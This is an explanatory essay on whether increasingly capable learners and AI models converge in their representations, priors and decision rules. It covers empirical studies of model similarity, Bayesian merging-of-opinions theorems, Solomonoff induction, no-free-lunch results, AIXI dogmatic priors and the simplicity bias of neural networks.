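# Do increasingly capable learners converge on the same priors and decision rules?

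## What would it mean for learners to converge?

In machine learning and the study of rational belief, separate learners converge when they become more alike as they gather data or grow more capable. They may become more alike in their predictions, in the internal activity behind those predictions, in the probabilities they assign, or in how they choose. Statisticians and philosophers have long asked whether people who start from different opinions must end in agreement once they share enough evidence. Large AI models have raised a new version of this question. In 2024 four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models of very different kinds are coming to encode the world in the same way. One of them, Phillip Isola, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*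 (2026) that half the research community finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to people using "converge" to mean several different things.

### The vocabulary

A *learner* is any system that changes its predictions or choices in response to data. A spam filter that grows stricter after its user flags ten messages is a learner, and so is a large neural network in training. *Capability* means how well a model performs over a broad range of tasks. It does not always increase with *scale*, which means size, data and computation. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. A Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got 65 per cent right, while a Qwen model with 14 billion got 51 per cent.

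A *prior* is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees the data. Someone who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than two-headed needs to see seven heads in a row before two-headed becomes more likely. *Inductive bias* is the broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. A learner that continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 has a bias toward simple arithmetic, whether or not anyone wrote a prior into it. An explicit prior is one form of inductive bias, and a network's design and training procedure are others.

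A *representation* is the vector of internal activity that a network uses to encode an input. When a language model processes the word "dog", each of the thousands of artificial neurons in a given layer takes on a value, and the list of those values is the layer's representation of "dog". Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the neurons in one have no counterparts in the other, so they compare the distances between representations within each network. *Representational similarity* is how closely these patterns of distances match, for instance whether both networks place "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "jellyfish".

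A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. For example, it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. *Probabilistic coherence* requires only that a set of probabilities obey the probability axioms. A forecast of 70 per cent for rain and 40 per cent for no rain violates them, and it exposes anyone who bets at those odds to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

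The remaining two concern choice. An agent has *preference coherence* if its choices are consistent enough for one utility function to describe them. A diner who chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup lacks preference coherence. A *decision rule* is the procedure an agent uses to choose, given its beliefs and preferences. If there is a 10 per cent chance of rain, someone who chooses by the average outcome may leave the umbrella at home, while someone who guards against the worst outcome takes it.

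### Two learners, three points

Suppose two learners receive the same three observations: the inputs 0, 1 and 2 came with the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The first learner settles on

f(x) = x,

and the second on

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2).

The extra term in g is zero at each of the three inputs, so both learners fit the data perfectly. But at x = 3, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 9.

More observations at the same three inputs will not help decide between f and g. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. Both f and g gave the data probability 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. An observation at x = 3 would decide between them, but every curve made by adding to whichever one fits a term that equals zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would fit too. Two learners can therefore fit the data perfectly and still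 have different inductive biases, which show in their predictions for inputs the data do not cover.

Something very similar happens in trained networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the network design used in today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

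The same researchers trained five kinds of network on sequences of moves along a line with five positions. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move. Next they gave each network small new tasks in which every position had a random label, and checked how often it assigned the same label to two sequences ending at the same position. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 out of 1 and the transformer scored 0.48. Networks that do equally well on the training task can therefore extrapolate quite differently, though these were small networks in toy worlds and the experiment doesn't establish how much of the result carries over to large general models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented a similar problem in medical imaging, language processing and other practical applications, where one training pipeline can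 produce many predictors that have equally good test scores but behave very differently in use.

### Four claims under one word

The claim that capable learners converge may mean that models agree more as capability grows, that they agree because they approach the truth, that each becomes internally consistent, or that all of them come to use the same rule. People move from each of these claims to the next without noticing, but none of them implies the next.

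Growing agreement need not come from learners getting closer to the truth, which is a poor explanation for why they also agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random picking. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. The 33 per cent baseline makes the finding look a little stronger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and an error in the answer key could mean that a shared "mistake" was correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a much smaller study, found confident errors in models from two companies and lists shared misconceptions, shared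 biases from training and flawed questions among the possible causes.

Getting closer to the truth does not make a learner consistent either. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days, and two forecasters both start out giving rain a 40 per cent chance and no rain 60 per cent. Their forecasts are coherent, because they sum to 100 per cent, but badly wrong. A year later, both give rain 71 per cent and no rain 31 per cent. They still agree with each other, and each number is now within a point of the truth, but their forecasts are no longer coherent because they sum to 102 per cent.

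Consistency does not determine the decision rule. Two agents with the same coherent probabilities and the same utility function can still choose differently in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to the choice it foresees. They differ because one judges an act by what it causes and the other by what it is evidence for. A shared rule also does not guarantee the agreement described in the first claim. Two people who both update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected winnings will bet differently on the coin above if one began at 99 to 1 and the other at even odds.

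### Rival explanations for agreement

When models do agree, at least five things could be responsible.

| Explanation | How it would produce agreement | Observation that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| A common world | The models' data record the same objects and regularities | Agreement survives between models with disjoint data, or with different kinds of data such as text and images |
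| Common training data | The models learn from overlapping collections, errors included | Agreement falls as experimenters reduce the overlap |
| Copying | One model trains on another's outputs | The student takes on the teacher's optional habits and does not drift toward other models |
| Common architecture | Similar designs process any input in similar ways | Untrained networks already resemble each other; likeness follows design |
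| Similar post-training | Developers train for the same assistant manner after the text-prediction phase | Agreement jumps between a base model and its post-trained version |

The natural way to test whether learners converge because they share a common world is to train them on disjoint data. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on two sets of 30,000 face photographs with no photograph in common. From the same starting noise, the generators produced visually similar faces, even across two architectures. These faces were closer to one another than to the nearest training photograph, which rules out memorisation as the explanation. But a simple linear formula that uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels already predicted much of the result, and the agreement dropped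 markedly when the researchers split the photographs so that the halves differed in those statistics. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) adds that generators trained on disjoint sets of celebrity portraits share their large-scale structure but diverge when the images they have to clean up contain only a little noise. Models trained on different kinds of data would give better evidence of a common world, because two halves of one collection share its statistics even when they share no picture.

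Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of common training data directly. They trained pairs of small networks of the same design and varied the share of training examples the two had in common from none to all. Representational similarity rose with the overlap in nearly every setting. It also rose when both networks saw identical images and only their labelling tasks became more alike. For example, networks were more similar when one labelled shape and digit and the other shape and colour than when one labelled only shape and the other only digit. So a common task is itself a cause of similarity, and most commercial language models share one.

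When one model copies another, the resemblance shows in behaviour that the task does not require. For example, an agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but looking up the reservation first is optional. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similarity measure that discounts compulsory calls, and tests it by training a student model on a teacher's outputs. By this measure, the student became more similar to the teacher and less similar to a model that had not taught it, while older measures showed it becoming more similar to both. Outside such an experiment, the evidence for copying is weaker. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the optional tool choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (82.6 against 81.0 per cent), which suggests copying but does not establish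 it. Models can also copy one another by accident when they train on machine-written text from the web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) finds that this can make models more alike but can also teach them concepts missing from their own data, and leaves open how much of the similarity among today's models it explains.

Of the possible explanations for similarity between models, shared architecture is the easiest to confuse with a measurement artefact. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another on a standard similarity measure, while trained networks scored 0.612. Some of the 0.864 may come from shared design and some from the measure. In the EPFL article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the computer scientist Maria Brbic asks why a measure should show any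 similarity between two independent, untrained models. One reason is that unrelated points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be almost equally far apart. *Null correction* subtracts the similarity that unrelated representations would show by chance, but the 0.864 has not been corrected in this way. Kim and colleagues compared models' errors instead. Among 349 open models, they found that pairs with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company 6.6 points more often. Accuracy still predicted agreement after they controlled for architecture and company.

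Post-training matters most for questions with no single correct answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models to name an example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and flowers. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and hammer 95 per cent for tools. Lightly post-trained models differed most from the common answers. In model families with public intermediate versions, the largest single step toward those answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to instructions.

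That makes fine-tuning look like the cause, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) gives reason to think it mostly uncovers a preference that was already there. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model didn't use the sandwich, and it compared time to a river in 48 of 100 attempts, though no example had mentioned a river. It picked up the sandwich comparison only when the examples included it five to seven times. The study measured how similar one model's answers were to each other, so the result bears on agreement between models only if their base models have the same preferences.

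### Level and trend, familiar and unfamiliar

Models can agree often without agreeing more as they become more capable. If they agree on 90 per cent of questions at every level of capability, there is no trend, whereas a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a clear trend even though the models still mostly disagree. Parikh's census found a high level of agreement, but it is much less certain that agreement rises with capability. After adjusting for the difference between flagship and cheaper models, Parikh found no overall change in agreement with release order, which is only a rough proxy for capability. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conformist over time, but in the Claude family the latest generation reversed the trend.

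Agreement between models can also rise simply because they become more accurate. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If each is right half the time, they agree on 33 per cent of questions (25 per cent where both are right and 8 per cent where they happen to make the same error). If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they agree on 81 per cent, although they still share nothing except the correct answers. This is why Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Open-ended questions avoid this problem because they have no correct answer, but measuring agreement on them can require a threshold for how similar two answers must be. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different leading models often give highly similar answers to such questions. As Parikh notes, a later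 re-examination found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the similarity threshold behind that result, though some of the effect survived. One-word answers need no threshold because they either match or do not.

How much learners agree also depends on which inputs researchers use. An input is *familiar* if it resembles the training data and *unfamiliar* otherwise. For the two learners above, a fourth observation at x = 1 would be familiar, while x = 3 was unfamiliar. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so one would expect agreement to be high on familiar inputs and lower on unfamiliar ones.

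Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On familiar materials, the strong models had similar representations, the weak models each differed in their own way, and models clustered by training data. On large molecules unlike anything most of them had seen, nearly all the models did badly and clustered by architecture instead. Their representations became more alike in overall layout, but less alike in which molecules they placed close together. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks fell back on a representation that left out the same information, and that each network's architecture determined what remained.

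## Does enough evidence make the starting prior irrelevant?

The learners that settled on f and g disagreed at x = 3 because nothing they had seen bore on it. Learners who start with different priors and keep gathering the same evidence will provably come to agree on some questions, but on others even ideal reasoners with unlimited data can still disagree.

### Two opinions about a coin

Ana and Ben watch someone toss a bent coin, and each wants to know the chance that the next toss lands heads. Both start with a Beta prior, a standard way of spreading belief over a coin's possible biases. A person with the prior Beta(a, b) forecasts as if they had already seen a heads and b tails, so after h heads in n tosses their probability for heads on the next toss is

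(a + h) / (a + b + n).

Ana starts with Beta(1, 1), which makes every bias equally likely. Ben starts with Beta(10, 2), because he expects heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.002 |

Ben never gives up his prior. His ten imaginary heads affect his estimate a lot after ten real tosses, but have almost no effect after a thousand.

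### When opinions must merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result, which covers any infinite sequence of observations, not just coin tosses. Let P be Ana's probabilities for everything that might happen in the sequence, and Q be Ben's. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, meaning that Ana has ruled out nothing that Ben thinks possible. Let dₙ be the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event after both have seen the first n observations. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q. If Ben has also ruled out nothing that Ana thinks possible, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under P as well.

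The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of the probabilities that Ben and Ana gave to the data so far. Absolute continuity guarantees that this ratio settles at a finite number above zero. If their forecasts still differed, new data would keep moving the ratio, so their forecasts must be nearly the same once it has settled.

The learners' predictions about the sequence they both observe merge, but they may still explain it differently, and the theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with the prior Beta(8, 1), whose first forecasts of heads were 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their forecasts for the next toss were about one percentage point apart. But dₙ was still 0.23, because the probabilities they gave to the coin's long-run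 frequency of heads being above a certain value differed by that much.

Merging fails completely if one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. No run of tosses will change either person's mind, so their forecasts stay 45 percentage points apart. Absolute continuity can also fail between reasonable people. Suppose Ben now gives a 30 per cent chance to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over all biases, while Ana still spreads all her belief evenly. Ana gives exact fairness a probability of zero only because a smooth prior gives zero probability to every exact value.

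A theorem in Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* implies that Ben must give a 70 per cent chance to merging with Ana, a 30 per cent chance to dₙ rising to 1, and no chance to any other outcome. If the coin is fair, he becomes almost certain that it is exactly fair, while she still gives that zero probability however many tosses she sees. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the guarantee of agreement comes from assuming absolute continuity, which they argue rationality does not require. They seem right about rationality, but the disagreement in this example is rather harmless, because Ana and Ben both come to put the chance of heads on the next toss close to 50 per cent. They differ only about whether the coin is exactly fair, which no finite number of tosses could settle.

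Their results for finite evidence matter more in practice. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a firm is insolvent and Ben thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. Someone tosses a fair coin and offers a prize if the firm is insolvent and the coin lands heads, or if the firm is solvent and it lands tails. Before the toss, Ana and Ben agree that the chance of a prize is 50 per cent. The coin lands heads, and Ana's probability of a prize drops to 10 per cent while Ben's rises to 90. Both have updated correctly on the same fact, but they now disagree about the prize because whether heads wins depends on whether the firm is insolvent, which they already disagreed about.

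### Infinitely many possibilities

Learners can also come to agree with each other without finding the truth. For a coin or an ordinary die, any prior that does not exclude the true probabilities will eventually lead to them. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this fails for a die with infinitely many faces. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet anyone who holds it becomes increasingly certain of a particular wrong distribution.

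This does not contradict Joseph Doob's older theorem that Bayesian estimates are consistent for almost all values of the unknown quantity. As Freedman points out in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, "almost all" here means almost all according to the prior. The theorem is therefore reassuring mainly to people who believe that the true value was drawn from their prior.

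Many Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman answered with priors that working statisticians had proposed. In one case, the task is to find the centre of a set of measurements whose errors have a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. For some shapes, the Bayesian estimate keeps jumping between two wrong values on either side of the centre as data accumulate, while the ordinary average or the median would find it. Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in problems with very many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Choosing a vague prior does not prevent this. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) describes a problem in which a family of bell-shaped priors always leads to the true function and flat priors usually do not.

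Linero's *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) gives a case that is easier to follow, based on a mistake he found while reviewing someone's work. An analyst wants to learn the distribution of a quantity such as height, and starts with a guess. A standard prior called a Dirichlet process treats the guess as worth α observations, so after N real observations the guess has weight α/(α + N) in the estimate and the data have the rest. If α is fixed, the guess's weight approaches zero as N grows. But the analyst does not know what α should be, and so puts a prior on α as well.

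Under a Dirichlet process, exact ties between observations are common unless α is large. Precisely measured heights never tie, so updating by Bayes' rule keeps raising the estimate of α as the data come in. The final estimate of the height distribution then depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off for large values, which few people would think of as a substantive opinion about height. With a half-normal prior, which falls off very fast, the estimate reaches the truth. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, it returns to the original guess, as if there were no data. With an exponential prior, it remains a blend of the truth and the guess. If that prior has mean 1, solving Linero's equation puts about 32 per cent of the final weight on the guess.

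Some conditions prevent these failures. Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior converges on the true distribution if the prior gives positive probability to distributions that predict the data almost as well as the true one does. This is a stricter requirement than resembling the true distribution. The proofs of these failures also concern infinite data. Diaconis and Freedman expected similar failures in large finite samples with many unknowns, but they did not prove it.

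### A prior for everything that a computer could produce

One way to avoid excluding the truth is to include every pattern that a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

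Short programs dominate the sum, so simple sequences get most of the probability. For every computable source μ, there is also a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every x, so M gives positive probability to every sequence that has positive probability under some computable source. As *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* recounts, Solomonoff used this bound to show that M's predictions converge rapidly to those of the true source whenever that source is computable.

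M depends on the choice of universal computer, and the standard answer to this worry is the *invariance theorem*. Suppose K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on computer U. For any two suitable universal computers U and V, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program for V also runs on U with a fixed-length translator in front of it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the programming languages Lisp and Python as an example, and notes that the constant may be large but does not matter for long enough strings.

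In practice the strings are often too short for the constant to be negligible. Suppose the constant is 50 bits, which is tiny for a translator, and that hypotheses A and B both fit all the data so far. On U, A needs a program of 100 bits and B needs 120, so the odds favour A by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. On V, A might need 130 bits and B 100, so the odds favour B by about a billion to one. The theorem allows this, because neither hypothesis's program length differs by more than 50 bits between the two computers. If A and B first make different predictions at the thousandth observation, users of U and V will agree on the first 999 and then make opposite, extremely confident forecasts for the next one.

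After enough data, the choice between any two given universal computers hardly matters, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every pair. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that, for any continuation of a short sequence, some universal computer will predict it. It suggests lengthening the sequence by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it. This should help where existing knowledge bears on the question, but it can't separate hypotheses that agree with all of that knowledge.

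There is a further difficulty, which is that no computer can calculate M. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual defences of the theory undermine each other. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of computer by pointing out that different versions of M converge, and the worry about computability by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations do not always converge with each other. Since every real learner is computable, the guarantee of agreement does not automatically carry over to real learners. (Logical induction, a theory of reasoners with limited computing power, takes another route.)

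### No free lunch

A learner that tries to be neutral by treating all possible worlds as equally likely has no basis for preferring one prediction to another, as David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows. Suppose a learner has to label ten inputs that were not in its training data, and each label is 0 or 1. There are 1,024 ways to label them. If all of these are equally likely whatever the training data were, every method gets five right on average, including one that always chooses the less plausible label. The theorem counts only inputs outside the training set, a choice that *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) discusses.

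*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the uniform distribution because under it the training data provide no evidence about the other labels. Similarly, spreading belief evenly over all sequences of heads and tails is the same as being certain that the coin is fair and its tosses independent. Someone who does so will still forecast a 50 per cent chance of heads after a thousand heads in a row. The uniform distribution is therefore a very strong assumption that the past is unrelated to the future, even though it seems neutral.

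Real data do not come uniformly from all possible worlds. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider methods that search for the best value of a function. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, these methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling any function's outputs among its inputs always gives a function in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps does not produce a map of any mountain range. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it. This fits with the simplicity bias described in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

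This reply gives some support to the idea that capable learners converge. If developers keep the learners that do well in our world, those learners will share the biases that help them do well here. But they may still differ on cases that have not yet affected any learner's success. For example, f and g would both pass a test at 0, 1 and 2.

### Acting is different from watching

So far, Ana and Ben have seen the same tosses whatever they believed, but an agent that acts sees only the results of what it tries. Suppose each of them now has five plays on a pair of slot machines. Both know that the left machine pays a dollar half the time. The right one pays a dollar either always or never, and Ana thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it always pays, while Ben thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Ben tries it, because a try costs him nothing on average and might reveal a better machine. Ana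 expects a try to cost her 40 cents on average and to gain her only 20 cents over the four remaining plays. She therefore stays on the left machine, and nothing she sees there can change her mind about the right one.

Ana would try the right machine too if she had a hundred plays, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a longer horizon does not always solve the problem. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed earlier. AIXI uses a prior of Solomonoff's kind over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less. Their *dogmatic prior* can be built to make AIXI follow any chosen computable policy.

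Start with an ordinary universal prior ξ and choose a policy π, however foolish. Next, define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the agent's first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. While the agent follows π, both ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. By Bayes' rule their relative weights never change, so the agent remains 99 per cent sure that any departure leads to hell. Even if ξ promised the maximum reward for departing, the expected value would be only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it never runs the test that could prove it wrong.

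The prior ξ′ gives every computable environment some weight, and the agent even learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly. But Leike and Hutter show that it can get stuck forever on one arm of a slot machine, or in any loop that yields a little reward. If π gets every third bit of a sequence right, the agent is right a third of the time on a task where random guessing is right half the time.

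An ordinary program needs at most 7 extra bits on the computer that produces the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01. A learner that only predicts would make a few more mistakes using that computer and then recover, but an agent may never recover. This is why no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

The dogmatic prior is as contrived as Freedman's, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the universal computer behind it unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a universal computer natural. They report that in 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. One could instead require a short translator to and from a reference computer, but someone would still have to choose that reference computer.

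A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever universal computer defines its prior. However, it must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may enter a trap that it can't leave. An ordinary Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally if it is patient enough and no mistake is permanent. The persistent disagreements are therefore likely to concern irreversible actions, which a sensible agent also hesitates to test.

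Both situations occur in AI. A language model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text is a watcher, because its guesses do not change the text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts determine what feedback it receives, so two models that start with different habits can collect different evidence.

### Which disagreements data remove

Shared data reduce the prior's influence fastest for events that are frequent and easy to observe, and slowly for rare ones. QuantEcon ran the sceptic and the optimist on 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses, dₙ was still 0.30 or more for about a third of the coins, and the five slowest to converge all landed heads less than 4 times in 1,000. Similarly, suppose someone thinks a dam's annual probability of failure is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A century without a failure lowers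 their probability for the higher figure only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

Disagreements about untried actions can last forever, but a single trial by anyone may end them. If Ben tells Ana what the right-hand machine paid and she believes him, she has no further reason to disagree.

Some counterfactual questions cannot be answered by any possible trial. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Ana thinks the drug does nothing. Ben thinks it cures everyone who would have stayed ill and stops everyone else from recovering. They disagree about whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. A randomised trial with a million patients would not settle this, because they both predict the same result.

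## Do neural networks share a bias toward simple solutions?

Wolpert showed that a learner that gives equal weight to every labelling of unseen inputs does no better than guessing on them. Neural networks do much better than guessing, so something must lead them to prefer some functions to others, although nobody writes a prior into them. One explanation is that the preference exists before training, because most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions.

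### A prior that nobody wrote down

A network's weights determine which function from inputs to outputs it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The network's prior probability for a function f, written P(f), is the chance that randomly chosen weights give f.

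They estimated these probabilities for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express nearly all of them. They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and recorded the function each one gave. Some functions came up again and again, although if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in a billion billion. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up in about 1 per cent of draws. If this formula held for all the functions, their probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can only confirm the top of that range.

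The common functions were all simple, as an upper bound from algorithmic information theory had predicted:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is a practical substitute for the length of the shortest program that produces f, which no computer can calculate in general. The researchers wrote the 128 outputs of f as a string and measured how well a standard method compressed it. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit, much as in Solomonoff's prior.

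The bound applies only if the parameter-function map is simple and many settings of the weights give the same function. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, only that any bias must take this form. Only the experiment shows that the bias exists and how large it is. Intuitively, the bias exists because a network outputs 0 for every input as long as one negative number in its last layer outweighs everything else, whereas a function without any pattern needs many weights to take precise values.

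### How strong the bias has to be

These results left open whether the bias is what makes networks generalise, because researchers could not easily change it while keeping the rest of the network the same. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* got around this by using tanh as the *activation function*, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. With tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the simplicity bias.

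The researchers trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a standard deviation of 8. Both did badly when the target function was very complex.

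The networks with the wider distribution still strongly preferred simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This preference was not enough to offset the growing number of functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what happened with a standard deviation of 1. If the probability instead falls by a factor of only 2^0.9 per bit, functions that are 100 bits more complex are, as a group, 2¹⁰ or about a thousand times more likely. Two networks can therefore both have a simplicity bias and still generalise very differently.

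### Does training add a bias of its own?

Developers train networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples, rather than by drawing random weights until some fit. SGD could favour some functions for reasons unrelated to how often random weights produce them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often SGD arrives at each function with how often random weights that fit the training data produce it. The paper estimated the frequency for random weights with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

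In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the researchers recorded how the networks labelled 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images. In a million runs each of SGD and random sampling, the same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of each method's results. The 913 labellings that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples.

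The two methods agreed more than their accuracy alone would explain. Both got fewer than two images in 100 wrong on average, but more than 160,000 labellings have three errors or fewer. The two methods must therefore usually have made their errors on the same images, some of which may be hard for any method.

Mingard and colleagues found similar results for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD, with small but measurable differences between the variants. In these experiments, training mostly preserved a bias the network already had. But the networks were small and the tasks had only two possible answers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which shares three authors with the SGD study, suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds on top of simplicity. So it is unclear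 how much the prior at random weights reveals about the largest models.

### The bias depends on the design

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with many different architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for instance by how rapidly the output varied with the input. Nearly all ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. In networks with tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

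Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, made the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, made them more complex. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. Its outputs looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training.

The same components affect language models. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has random weights, but the text it generates is more repetitive than random text. Changing the activation function changed how repetitive the text was, with effects similar to those in the simpler networks.

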